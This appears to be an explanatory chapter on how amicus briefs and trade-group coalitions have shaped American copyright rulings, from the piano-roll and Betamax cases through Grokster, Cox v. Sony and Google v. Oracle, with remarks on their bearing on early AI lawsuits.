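# Amicus Coalitions and Trade Groups in the First AI Court Cases

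## What an amicus brief is and how one can affect a ruling

An amicus curiae (Latin for "friend of the court"; plural amici) is a person or body that is not a party to a case but files a written argument, called a brief, to advise the court. The politician Henry Clay filed the first amicus brief in the United States, according to the American Bar Association's *Amicus Briefs* (2015). The Supreme Court had asked him for help with a dispute over a land agreement between Kentucky and Virginia. Courts still occasionally appoint an amicus, but nearly all amici today volunteer, and most want one side to win. In the first American lawsuits over artificial intelligence, amici have included trade groups (associations that companies in an industry fund to represent their common interests), authors' organizations, professors and state governments. Organizations that sign one brief, or that file separate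 briefs by arrangement for the same side, form an amicus coalition.

All the cases covered here are American. Amici probably matter more in the United States than elsewhere, mostly because American courts can strike down statutes and the rulings of higher courts bind lower ones. A single decision on how an old copyright statute applies to a new technology can therefore settle the matter for a whole industry until Congress acts. In countries with codified law, such as France, a ruling does not formally bind later courts, so outsiders have less reason to argue over it. British rulings do bind, but British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and an outsider needs the court's permission to be heard. The US Supreme Court does not require permission. Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court* counts 15,481 amicus briefs in 2,942 cases from the 2017 to 2025 terms. Three-quarters of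 the filers appear only once. The libertarian Cato Institute led the most briefs, 320, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, led 263.

Unlike a party, an amicus cannot call witnesses, settle or appeal, is not bound by the judgment, and needs the court's permission to speak at an appeal hearing. An intervenor is an outsider that the court lets in as a party because the case threatens some legal interest of its own. Federal rule-makers are now drafting a rule on intervention in appeals. Under the draft described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026), that interest must exist "apart from the precedential effect of a decision". Suppose a publisher sues one AI company for copying its books. The result could matter a great deal to a rival that trains its models in the same way, but only because later courts may follow it. Under the draft, the rival should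 file as an amicus.

A trade group may pay for both lobbyists and amicus briefs. A lobbyist can meet a legislator in private and point to the votes and donations at stake, but an amicus files in public, the other side can answer, and a judge who adopts the argument has to justify it on legal grounds.

### Who may file, and who must say who paid

Rule 37 of the Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026) lets anyone file an amicus brief if they meet the deadline and have a lawyer admitted to practise there. Before January 1, 2023, a private amicus also needed either the parties' consent or the Court's permission (Supreme Court, 2022). When the side that lost in the lower court petitions the Court to take the case, its supporters generally have 30 days from docketing to file a brief of up to 6,000 words. If the Court takes the case, amici may file again within seven days of the brief they support,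 with a limit of 8,000 words, or 9,000 for governments.

An amicus brief must disclose, in a footnote on its first page, whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and whether a party or its lawyer paid towards it. The footnote must also name anyone else who paid, except the amicus itself, its members and its lawyers. An AI company that belongs to a trade group and is not a party to the case can therefore pay for the group's brief without being named. A company that is a party must disclose money meant for the brief, but not its ordinary dues to the group. Unlike other corporate filers, corporate amici do not have to list their parent companies and large shareholders, an exemption the Supreme Court (2026) kept when it revised its rules in February.

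Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29 governs amicus briefs in the federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court. The federal government and the states may file without permission, while everyone else needs the consent of all parties or the court's permission. Briefs are normally limited to 6,500 words, half the limit for a party's main brief. They are again due seven days after the side they support files its brief. The court can strike a brief that would force a judge off the case, and the disclosure duties closely resemble those in the Supreme Court.

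A stricter version of Rule 29 did not take effect on December 1, 2026, as planned. It would have required an organization to name any member who had joined within the past 12 months and had given more than $100 towards the brief, in order to identify donors who join a group just to fund a brief anonymously. Dever and Eid (2026) withdrew the proposed amendments in March, in *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*, after senior judges objected that members might stop contributing if they had to be named. In April the advisory committee voted 5–1, with one abstention, to delete the requirement.

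The revised text would require a brief to give the date the amicus was created, if that was less than a year ago, and to disclose whether a party owns or controls the amicus. But a group's members could still pay for its brief without being named. As Eid reports, the committee knew that this allows "easy evasion". It kept the exception because a group generally speaks for its members, and because ending it would most burden small groups that have to collect money from members for each brief. The rules committee above it approved the new text in June, according to the U.S. Courts' *Sen. Whitehouse and Rep. Johnson (23-AP-K)*, a page that tracks proposals to change the rule. The Judicial Conference (the federal courts' policy-making body) and the Supreme Court consider it next, and then Congress has a chance to object. On the usual calendar, the change cannot take effect before December 2027,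 so the older rule governs the AI appeals of 2025 and 2026.

District courts, where federal cases begin, let the judge decide whether to accept an amicus brief. *Proposal for Federal Rule of Civil Procedure on District Court Amicus Briefs* (Shapiro, 2021) criticizes the "hodgepodge of often unwritten local practices". Shapiro and the two colleagues who co-wrote it file such briefs for a living at the law firm Gibson Dunn, so they had an interest in clearer rules. They found about 300 district court cases a year with amicus briefs, or 0.1% of civil cases, compared with 500 to 1,000 a year in the courts of appeals, where the share is 1–2%. The district court in Washington, D.C. is one of the few with a written rule. Everyone except governments needs permission to file there, and a private amicus must explain why no party already represents its position. Elsewhere a judge can simply decline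 a brief, as the judge in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI did with one. Most AI rulings so far come from district courts, where amici have the weakest claim to be heard.

### Posner's test and the case for letting briefs in

Richard Posner, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago, made the best-known argument for rejecting amicus briefs in *Voices for Choices v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (2003). The case concerned an Illinois statute on what telephone companies could charge competitors for using their networks. Two outside groups asked to file briefs supporting the telephone companies: the leaders of both houses of the Illinois legislature, which had passed the statute, and a union with more than half a million members in the industry. Posner refused both requests.

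Posner's test is whether the brief will give the judges ideas, arguments, theories, insights, facts or data that the parties' briefs lack. An amicus is more likely to pass if a party has poor representation, if the ruling may materially affect another case in which the amicus has a direct interest, or if the amicus knows something the parties do not. The reasons for the test are partly practical, since judges have too much to read, opponents have to pay lawyers to respond, and parties solicit briefs to get around their own length limits. Posner also objected on principle that the two briefs merely announced how the filers would vote, when "they have no vote". Legislators may properly ask who supports a bill, because a statute passes when it has "more political muscle behind than in front of" it, but judges may not decide cases by asking who supports each side.

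The court in Chicago acted on its opinion, granting leave for amicus briefs in only six of the cases it decided in 2010, the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2014) reported. District judges elsewhere, who have no rule of their own on such briefs, have also cited the opinion. The legal database vLex lists examples from Washington, D.C. in 2014 and Oklahoma in 2023.

A year before Posner, Samuel Alito, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, had argued the opposite in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner*. Judges can easily ignore a useless brief, but if a colleague has already turned away a good one, they can't use it. Frequent filers say much the same. When an earlier draft of Rule 29 would have made every private amicus ask the court for permission to file, the Atlantic Legal Foundation objected in *ALF Urges U.S. Judicial Conference To Reject Amicus Brief Rules Change* that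 the step would burden courts and invite pointless opposition, and that judges should instead give each brief the weight it deserves. The committee went back to allowing briefs by consent.

Courts now mostly take a permissive approach to admitting amicus briefs. Judge Posner conceded that many courts would rather ignore briefs than screen them. The Supreme Court's Rule 37 now discourages amicus briefs that repeat the parties' arguments, but nobody checks for repetition before the clerk files them. A brief's presence on the docket is therefore poor evidence that any judge found it useful.

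### How one ruling comes to bind other courts

A precedent is an earlier ruling that later courts must follow (a binding precedent) or may follow (a persuasive one). Only the reasoning needed to decide the case can bind later courts. Other remarks in the opinion are called dicta, and later judges may use or ignore them.

A district court's ruling binds only the parties, so another judge in the same court can decide the same question the opposite way. Many important rulings at this level come at summary judgment, when the judge decides without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. If the parties then settle, no higher court reviews the ruling.

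An appeal normally goes to three judges of a court of appeals. Their published ruling binds every district court in their region, called a circuit, and later panels of the same court. It does not bind other circuits, so federal courts in California and New York can read the same federal statute differently. The Supreme Court's reading binds every court in the country, but the Court chooses its cases, and a disagreement between circuits is a common reason for taking one. On questions of state law, which include most personal injury claims, the state's highest court has final authority, and a federal judge who gets such a case has to predict how that court would rule.

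A party usually can't appeal until the trial court has finished. Two exceptions, both forms of interlocutory appeal, matter for AI cases because they can bring a question to a higher court months or years earlier. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1292(b), the trial judge can certify an order for immediate appeal if it involves a controlling question of law, if there is substantial ground for disagreement about the answer, and if an early answer may end the case sooner. The court of appeals can still refuse to hear it. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23(f) covers class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Either side has 14 days to ask the court of appeals to review a decision to allow or refuse the class, and doesn't need the trial judge's approval. A defendant facing a very large class may prefer to settle rather than risk a trial, so this appeal can be the last real chance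 to contest the case.

After a panel rules, the losing side can ask for en banc rehearing, a second hearing by the full court. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is so large that it uses 11 of its judges instead. Amici may support or oppose the request, but they need the court's permission even if every party consents, and their briefs are limited to 2,600 words.

Multidistrict litigation, or MDL, gathers similar federal lawsuits before one district judge for pretrial proceedings. That judge's rulings set no binding precedent, but they apply across all the gathered cases, which can number in the thousands. An amicus who persuades an MDL judge can therefore influence many cases at once.

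### The legal questions in the AI cases

The copyright cases turn mostly on fair use, the American rule that some copying needs no permission. The statute lists four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

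A magazine critic who quotes two paragraphs from a 300-page novel would easily win a fair use case. Although the magazine is a business, the review's purpose is criticism, which differs from the novelist's purpose. Lawyers call such a use transformative, and it favours the critic. The second factor favours the novelist, since fiction gets stronger protection than fact. Two paragraphs are very little, unless they give away the heart of the book. And nobody will read the review in place of the novel. A savage review may ruin sales, but courts do not count that harm because it comes from persuading readers, not from replacing the book. If the magazine printed the whole novel beside the review, it would almost certainly lose. Courts have no formula for weighing the factors, so amici have plenty of room to argue.

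Cases about harm from chatbots involve other areas of law. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller liable for injuries from a defective product, in many states even if it was careful, so lawyers dispute whether a chatbot is a "product." The First Amendment to the Constitution bars the government, including courts, from abridging freedom of speech, and AI companies can invoke it if a chatbot's output counts as speech.

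### Four ways a brief could act on a judge

An amicus brief can properly add general facts, such as how publishers license books. Judges learn how a language model works largely from experts the two sides pay, and a group of engineers or librarians may know something that neither side wants to mention. But nobody cross-examines an amicus. The parties must prove with evidence what a particular company copied and when, and an appeals court works from the trial court's record.

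An amicus brief can also give the court a legal rule to adopt. A party will accept almost any ground that lets it win, but an amicus that expects to be in court next year cares more about how the rule is worded. It may offer a narrower ground or a test that neither side has proposed, though appeals courts rarely decide an issue that only an amicus has raised.

An amicus brief can also warn a judge that a ruling could hurt people whom neither party has any reason to mention, such as small developers or authors without a publisher. The judge may then choose a narrower holding to spare them. But these warnings are forecasts that a judge has few means of checking, and they often come from the people who would be harmed.

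Last, briefs can show how many interests a ruling affects. Posner refused to count briefs as votes, which seems sound when a court is deciding who is right. His refusal is less convincing when a court is choosing whether to hear a case. Judges considering a petition to the Supreme Court or a request for en banc rehearing have to assess, among other things, whether the case matters beyond the parties, and a large number of briefs is some evidence that it does. Who signs may also matter. According to the committee note that Eid published with the new Rule 29, courts sometimes treat the identity of an amicus as relevant.

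Some of these kinds of influence are easier to detect than others. When a judge borrows a fact or rule from a brief, the opinion may cite the brief, but a judge who took a case because forty organizations asked doesn't need to mention it. Even a citation doesn't prove that a brief influenced the ruling, since judges also cite briefs to support conclusions they had already reached.

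## Piano rolls and videotape, 1908 to 1984

Enough records survive from two old copyright cases to look for outside influence in some detail. The first case was about piano rolls. The second was about home videotape recorders, and briefs in the OpenAI copyright case of 2026 still recount it. The copyright owners lost both times, and both times the Supreme Court said that Congress could change the law. Congress did so within about a year of the first ruling but never reversed the second.

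### A lawsuit that another company paid for

In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a piano roll is a "copy" of the song it plays. A piano roll is a long strip of paper with holes punched in it. As the strip moves through a player piano, each hole lets air into a duct, and the air pressure makes the machine sound a note. By 1902 at least 70,000 such instruments were in use in the United States, and manufacturers made more than a million rolls that year. In June 1902 White-Smith, a Boston music publisher, sued the Apollo Company for selling rolls of two of its songs, "Kentucky Babe" and "Little Cotton Dolly". The copyright statute gave White-Smith the sole right to print and copy its music but did not mention piano rolls.

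*Punched Holes* (Paul, 2024), a history based on the trial record, traces the suit and its funding to the Aeolian Company of New York, the biggest manufacturer of mechanical instruments in North America and the main competitor of the firm that made Apollo's player pianos. The Music Publishers Association, the publishers' trade group, had thought for several years about suing roll makers, but none of its members acted until an Aeolian representative approached them. Aeolian's president said publicly that the company would pay composers and publishers if its competitors did too, but he did not disclose that it had secretly signed contracts with several of the association's members. The contracts gave Aeolian the exclusive right to make rolls of their music for 35 years, in return for a 10% royalty on each roll.

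In 1902, copyright owners had no right to control piano rolls of their music. If the courts recognized one, Aeolian would already hold it for much of the country's popular music. Its rolls fitted only its own machines, so owners of other player pianos would have far less music to play.

Aeolian had signed contracts with more than 80 publishers and promised in them to sue and obtain a Supreme Court decision, according to the House Committee on Patents' *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909). A pamphlet written at Aeolian's request put its legal spending at $50,000, which Mostly IP History's blog post *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) estimates at more than $1.2 million in today's money. The post also describes an odd motion in the archived case file, in which Apollo asked the justices to dismiss the case shortly before the argument because too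 little money was at stake. The post suggests that Apollo may have been a willing defendant in a test case and that Aeolian wanted to get out before it lost. This is a guess, and Apollo had an ordinary reason to want the case to end there, since it had won in both lower courts.

Today's disclosure rules for amici would not expose an arrangement like Aeolian's, because they do not cover money for a party's lawsuit.

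Outsiders also filed three briefs with the Court's permission. Only one, from the composer Victor Herbert, supported White-Smith. The Connorized Music Company supported Apollo, as did two instrument makers, De Kleist and Wurlitzer, in a joint brief. Herbert's lawyer, Nathan Burkan, had other clients with a stake in the result. He represented the Music Publishers' Association in the talks on a new copyright law, according to the House Committee on Patents' *Arguments before the Committee on Patents of the House of Representatives* (1906), and he wrote Aeolian's pamphlet. Whether Aeolian paid for Herbert's brief is unknown.

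Apollo won without a dissent. Justice William Day defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even skilled roll makers could not read music from the holes, so Day treated a roll as part of a machine. Earlier American and English courts had reached the same result, and Congress had since amended the copyright law several times without changing it. Day accepted that roll makers might be using songs without paying for them, but thought this was a matter for the legislature. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with some reluctance. He thought anything that mechanically reproduces a composition ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should widen the statute if it was too narrow, unless some other policy weighed against doing so.

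Day's opinion cites none of the three outside briefs. His main points, including that courts should leave any extension of copyright to Congress, all appear in the official summary of Apollo's own argument. The roll makers' briefs may have made the justices more comfortable with that result, but nothing in the record shows it. Aeolian's influence is much better documented, although it was limited to getting the question before the Court.

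### Two cents a roll

Congress was already rewriting the copyright laws. In 1905 and 1906 the Librarian of Congress, Herbert Putnam, invited nearly thirty associations to conferences on a new bill. Putnam told the House Committee on Patents that these associations were mainly interested in protecting copyright. The music publishers' delegates included Burkan and Walter Bacon, the treasurer of White-Smith. No association of piano or roll makers was invited. The bill that followed in May 1906 gave copyright owners complete control over devices that reproduced their music.

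The manufacturers appeared at the hearings instead, though Aeolian did not. John J. O'Connell, who was also one of Apollo's lawyers, warned on behalf of several New York firms that the bill would give one company a monopoly of music rolls. He said his clients could accept paying composers as long as any manufacturer that paid could use the music. Herbert and the bandleader John Philip Sousa complained that roll and record makers were using their work without paying them.

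Harry Henn, a law professor at Cornell, traced the bill's progress in a study published in the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). The Senate committee backed control over mechanical reproduction and the House committee opposed it, mainly because the opponents wanted to wait for the Supreme Court. New bills were introduced in December 1907, and the committees again put off a decision until the Court ruled. Aeolian's test case therefore helped delay a statute that could have given the company what it wanted.

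Hearings resumed a month after the ruling. By then few people still argued that composers should get nothing, and the dispute was over whether they should have complete control. Senator Reed Smoot, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that the interested groups settle it among themselves. Songwriters, piano makers and phonograph companies agreed that anyone should be able to record a song for a standard royalty. The songwriters and piano makers also accepted a flat rate of two cents, but the phonograph companies thought this too high for cheap records. When White-Smith sued, the phonograph trade "knew nothing and cared less about the suit", according to The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908), although the ruling turned out to matter a good deal to it. Some music publishers then opposed the deal, and no bill emerged before the session ended in June.

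The U.S. *1909 Copyright Act* set up a compulsory licence, which is permission that a copyright owner has to give at a price fixed by law. An owner could still refuse to let anyone record a song. But once the owner had used the song on a roll or record, or allowed someone else to, any other manufacturer could do the same for two cents a copy. If Aeolian bought the exclusive rights to a new march and issued a roll of it, Apollo could cut its own roll and owe only two cents for each copy, so Aeolian's exclusive contracts were of little use. The new right over rolls and records also covered only music published after the act took effect on July 1, 1909, so Apollo could go on selling "Kentucky Babe" without paying anyone.

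The evidence of influence is much stronger for Congress than for the Court. The House Committee on Patents wrote that it had first intended to give composers full control but changed its mind when the hearings showed that a "mechanical-music trust" would probably follow. The committee had some of Aeolian's contracts on file. The licence it wrote gave O'Connell's clients roughly the terms he had asked for. O'Connell may have overstated the danger of a monopoly. Bacon complained in 1909 that the manufacturers had greatly exaggerated the risk, and that Aeolian had made matters worse by not answering them. Both men were speaking for companies with money at stake, but the contracts are hard to dismiss as evidence of that risk.

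Paul concludes that Aeolian gained nothing from seven years of litigation and lobbying. The publishers lost in court but won a royalty on new songs. The rate was still two cents when Henn wrote his study in 1956.

### Twenty-seven briefs about the Betamax

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) concerned the Betamax, a machine for taping television programmes at home. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976, seeking damages and an order to stop it from making and marketing the machines. They sought nothing from the viewers who did the taping. They alleged contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe. Earlier cases of indirect infringement had involved people such as dance hall owners and the contractors they supervised. An article from Marquette Law School describes *Sony* as the first case in which anyone tried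 to hold a machine's maker liable under copyright law for how its customers used it. Sony won at trial in 1979, and the studios won on appeal in 1981.

Amici filed three briefs about piano rolls and 27 about the Betamax. Fifteen of the Betamax briefs asked the U.S. Supreme Court to rule for Sony. Many of these came from companies that could expect to be sued next or lose sales, including rival manufacturers Hitachi, Toshiba and Sanyo, tape makers 3M and TDK, and the retailer Sears. The Consumer Electronics Group, a trade group, filed its own brief. So did the American Library Association, a committee of educators and a consumer council from Virginia, none of which sold recorders.

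Ten briefs supported the studios, according to the list published with the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. The filers included trade groups for films, records, music publishing and book publishing, as well as the broadcaster CBS, the Authors League, and unions of screenwriters and stagehands. One lawyer, Jon Baumgarten, worked on the briefs of both the book publishers and the music publishers, which suggests some coordination. Missouri and 16 other states filed a brief for neither side, and so did a committee of New York City lawyers.

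The justices heard the case in January 1983 and ordered a second argument for October, saying only that they had not finished studying it. Sony won 5–4 in January 1984. Above the Law's *Remembering Justice John Paul Stevens* (2019) calls Stevens's majority opinion one of the most significant copyright opinions in 35 years.

The Copyright Act does not say when one person is liable for another's infringement, so Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company may sell an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses even if some buyers use it to infringe a patent. Applied to copyright, the rule allows selling copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even when the company knows some customers will infringe.

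The Betamax passed because most owners used it for time-shifting, or recording a programme to watch it once later. Stevens gave two reasons why this was lawful. First, many owners of television programmes did not mind. Officials from the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues had said so at trial, and the head of the National Religious Broadcasters had also testified for Sony. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of what was on television, and Stevens would not let them block a machine that other producers welcomed. Second, time-shifting at home was fair use even when the owner did object. It was not commercial, and the studios had admitted that it had not harmed them so far and could not show that it was likely to. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought that fair use protected people who add something of their own, such as scholars,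 and that a viewer who tapes a whole film to watch at home does not.

The main text of Stevens's opinion cites no amicus brief, but footnote 16 discusses the amici. The studios had treated supporting briefs from copyright owners as evidence. Stevens replied that the wishes of amici are not evidence and did not influence the decision, and that the Court reads their briefs only for help with the legal questions. Posner took much the same view 19 years later when he refused to count briefs as votes.

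But the Court did rely on what the sports leagues wanted, though they were not parties either. League officials had testified at the trial, where the studios could question them, and the Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's finding based on their testimony. The film and record industries' trade groups could only state their objections in briefs. A trade group that wants judges to rely on a fact about its industry should therefore try to get a witness into the trial.

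Sony's 15 briefs, which came from a wide range of businesses and institutions, did not necessarily decide the case, even though the margin was one vote. Stevens worried about what a ruling against Sony would do to producers and viewers outside the case, but he did not need a brief to give him that idea. The trial judge had already written that banning the machine would deprive the public of its lawful uses, and Stevens quoted that passage.

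### Who had to ask Congress

Stevens defended the Court's "consistent deference to Congress when major technological innovations alter the market for copyrighted materials". He listed *White-Smith* among his examples. The Constitution gives Congress the job of deciding how far copyright extends, and Congress is better able to balance all the interests that a new technology affects. The 1909 licence is a good example of the second point. A court could have told Apollo to stop selling rolls, but it could hardly have worked out a two-cent royalty with the songwriters and piano makers and applied it to the whole industry. (The wider argument for leaving rules to legislatures comes up again with AI safety.)

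This deference still had a large practical effect, because the existing rule stayed in force until Congress acted. After January 1984 the studios needed a bill to pass both houses, while the electronics companies only had to stop it in one. The studios lobbied for a royalty on video recorders and blank tapes but did not get it. In 1992 Congress imposed a royalty on digital audio recorders and their blank media, but not on video. A 1998 law required video recorders to respond to certain copy-protection signals but did not make selling the recorders an infringement. Congress never wrote Stevens's test into the Copyright Act, so the courts could still narrow it.

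The music publishers were in a better position in 1908 than the film studios were in 1984. Congress was already halfway through a complete rewrite of the law, and the publishers needed only a clause in a bill that many other groups wanted. Their opponents were also willing to pay, provided that everyone paid the same. In 1984, Congress had finished its last major revision only eight years earlier, the electronics industry was fighting any royalty, and many voters owned a recorder. These differences probably explain most of the contrast, though confirming this would require the lobbying records of the 1980s.

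In March 2005, 21 years after the Betamax ruling, film and music companies hoped to limit it in a case on file-sharing software that the Supreme Court was about to hear. "Sony has been our Magna Carta," the electronics industry's chief lobbyist, Gary Shapiro, told reporters, quoted in *P2P Companies Set Stage for Supreme Court Appearance*. His trade group, the Consumer Electronics Association, filed a joint amicus brief in the case with a computer industry association and the Home Recording Rights Coalition.

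## File sharing, software and online platforms, 1997 to 2026

The film and music companies won the file-sharing case, *MGM v. Grokster*, unanimously in June 2005, but they did not persuade the Supreme Court to narrow the Betamax ruling. The justices relied on a separate rule against inducing infringement, which several amici had recommended. Of the cases covered here, this one comes closest to showing that a brief supplied the rule a court adopted.

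Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. Both companies made their money from advertising, so more copying meant more income. The Ninth Circuit had still ruled for them. It found that the software had substantial lawful uses, such as sharing public domain books. It also found that, because no central server handled the files, the companies did not know of particular infringements in time to stop them.

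The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* lists 13 amicus briefs on whether the Court should take the case and 55 on the merits, about twice as many as in the Betamax case. The federal government backed the studios, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *MGM Studios v Grokster*, and its lawyer argued alongside theirs.

Justice David Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reprints, makes a company liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The copyright owner must prove that object from what the company said or did. If it does, the product's lawful uses are no defence. Souter found plenty of evidence that both companies had this object. They had tried to attract users of Napster, an earlier service that the music industry had sued, and StreamCast had drafted an advertisement asking what people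 would do to get around Napster's coming fees. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more as infringement grew. Souter added that neither the failure to filter nor the advertising model would be enough without other evidence of intent.

### Tracing the inducement rule

The idea of liability for inducing infringement was much older than the briefs. Patent law had explicitly prohibited inducement since 1952, and in 1971 a federal appeals court in New York listed it among the forms of contributory copyright infringement. The Supreme Court remarked in a footnote to its Betamax opinion that Sony did not "intentionally induce" its customers to infringe. But courts had rarely used the idea in copyright cases, and in 2004 two people proposed reviving it within about six weeks of each other.

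On June 6, 2004, Lee Hollaar, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, published *Sony Revisited*. He had read the justices' drafts and letters from the Betamax case and concluded that later courts had overlooked inducement. On the paper's web page, Hollaar (2004) describes it as perhaps the first to examine whether inducement was still part of copyright law after the Betamax ruling. On July 22, Andrew Greenberg, a lawyer speaking for the engineers' association IEEE-USA, testified to the Senate about a bill against inducing infringement. He opposed letting copyright owners restrict a technology with lawful uses unless its developer had actively induced infringement (*IEEE-USA Testifies for Balance in Copyright Policy*, 2004). IEEE-USA thought that neither the bill nor existing law struck the right balance. The bill did not pass.

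On January 24, 2005, Hollaar and IEEE-USA filed briefs in *Grokster*. So did the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade group of more than 150 companies and nearly 200 individuals, and Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch, who had sponsored the failed bill. None of the four took a side. The trade group worried that if the Court rewrote the Betamax test for file sharing, it might also unsettle patent law, where the test came from. One of the group's directors came from General Electric, which owned most of a studio suing Grokster, but the brief discloses that GE took no part in drafting it or voting to file it.

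The Court did almost exactly what the association had asked. It left the Betamax test alone, borrowed inducement from patent law, and sent the case back to the lower courts. Hollaar's *Brief of Professor Lee A. Hollaar as Amicus Curiae* is even closer to the Court's opinion on the question of proof. It suggested looking at whether a service depended on infringement for its income and whether it replaced one that a court had already shut down, and both points resemble the evidence Souter used. Hollaar also complained that the Ninth Circuit's ruling gave services a reason to avoid filters, since a filter might suggest that they controlled their users. Souter's opinion gave them a reason to use filters, because it treated a company's failure to filter as additional evidence against it.

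This resemblance is not proof. Souter cites none of these briefs for the inducement rule, and the studios had their own inducement claim and a record full of material about Napster. Frischling and Bitton (2006) also point out in *Grokking Grokster* that the Court's version of the rule differs from the one in patent law. The trade group had wanted plaintiffs to show some outward act of encouragement, and had warned against liability based only on a supplier's state of mind. But Souter counted StreamCast's draft advertisements as evidence even though nobody had shown that the public ever saw them.

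IEEE-USA proposed inducement before the Court adopted it, but Hollaar had proposed it earlier, and both were reviving an idea already available to judges. The neutral briefs may have mattered most by showing the justices how to avoid the harder question of whether Grokster passed the Betamax test. Souter noted that the parties and many of the amici thought that test would decide the case. Three justices joined an opinion doubting that Grokster passed it, three joined another saying that it did, and three expressed no view. All nine could decide the case on inducement without settling that disagreement.

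The Consumer Electronics Association and its two allies had told the Supreme Court that any new theory of inducement should come from Congress, and a group of telephone and internet companies made the same argument in a separate brief. The law firm Wiley Rein & Fielding represented both groups. Its press release, *Supreme Court's Grokster Ruling Reaffirms Key Aspects of Sony Defense*, presents the outcome as partly a success, which is fair, since the Betamax test survived. But although the argument for leaving new technology to Congress had helped Sony in 1984, the Court adopted an inducement rule only months after a bill on the same subject had failed.

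Inducement became much more important in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who infringed their copyrights. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox. Crouch (2026) explains in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that a provider is not liable merely because it knows about infringement and keeps the service running. It must have intended the infringement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, that intent can be proved only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or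 sold a service tailored to it.

Patent specialists again filed briefs in *Cox*. Duan's *Brief of a Professor of Patent Law as Amicus Curiae* (2025) supported neither party. The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA), a lawyers' group that had also filed in *Grokster*, wanted to keep material contribution to infringement as an additional basis for liability. In *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), AIPLA observes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion is consistent with its brief. Only one other justice joined that opinion, and the seven-justice majority rejected the additional basis.

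Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* describes possible consequences of *Cox* for generative AI. If a user got a chatbot to reproduce a song's lyrics and the publisher sued the developer for contributing to the infringement, the publisher would have to show that the developer intended such copying. Even many complaints would not be enough. The ruling is much less useful to a developer accused of copying the lyrics to train the model, because that is a claim of direct infringement.

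### Briefs as a source of facts

Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the opinion favouring Grokster on the Betamax test, used amicus briefs mostly for facts. He cited one from a file-sharing trade group on new lawful uses of the technology, and one from law professors on the growth of paid downloads. The briefs conflicted on whether Grokster could filter out infringing files. Companies that sold filters told the Court it was easy, while several computer science professors, who appeared to have no stake in the case, agreed with Grokster that it was not. Breyer asked, "Which account should a judge credit?" and answered that judges applying the Betamax test usually do not have to choose. Even with dozens of briefs and a large record, the Court had no good way to settle an engineering dispute between amici whom nobody had cross-examined.

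Sixteen years later Breyer wrote the majority opinion in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which depended heavily on how programmers work. When Google built its Android phone system, it copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from Java, a programming language and platform that Oracle now owns. Declaring code names and organizes the ready-made tasks available to programmers. For example, a programmer who wants the larger of two numbers types a short command, the declaring code identifies the task, and separate "implementing code" carries it out. Google wrote its own implementing code but kept Java's commands so that programmers who already knew them could start writing for Android right away.

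A jury found Google's copying of a software interface to be fair use, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, overturned the verdict. The Supreme Court then ruled 6–2 for Google. According to Oyez's summary, the majority assumed that copyright could cover a software interface and found Google's limited copying fair.

The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for Google v. Oracle, *No. 18-956*, records briefs from law professors, technology trade groups, software companies and an art foundation, among several dozen filed. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle* is by one of 65 intellectual property scholars who signed a single brief for Google. The federal government supported Oracle.

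Breyer used several of the briefs on Google's side to explain why copying an interface can help software develop:

- A group of copyright scholars thought that the copying may have kept things consistent for people who already programmed in Java.
- Microsoft argued that fair use of functional code creates opportunities for the whole market.
- Eighty-three computer scientists described how copied interfaces had helped popular programming languages spread.
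- The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, warned that copyright in functional code could give its owner power over competitors once the code had become an industry standard.

Dorsey & Whitney's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) notes that Breyer cited the first three of these groups to support what the trial record already showed. Jurors had heard that programmers rely on skills they already have and that companies routinely reuse each other's interfaces. The amici, who were well placed to know, could say that this was true across the industry. Breyer could probably have reached the same result from the testimony alone, but the briefs made it easier for him to generalize about software from a dispute between two companies.

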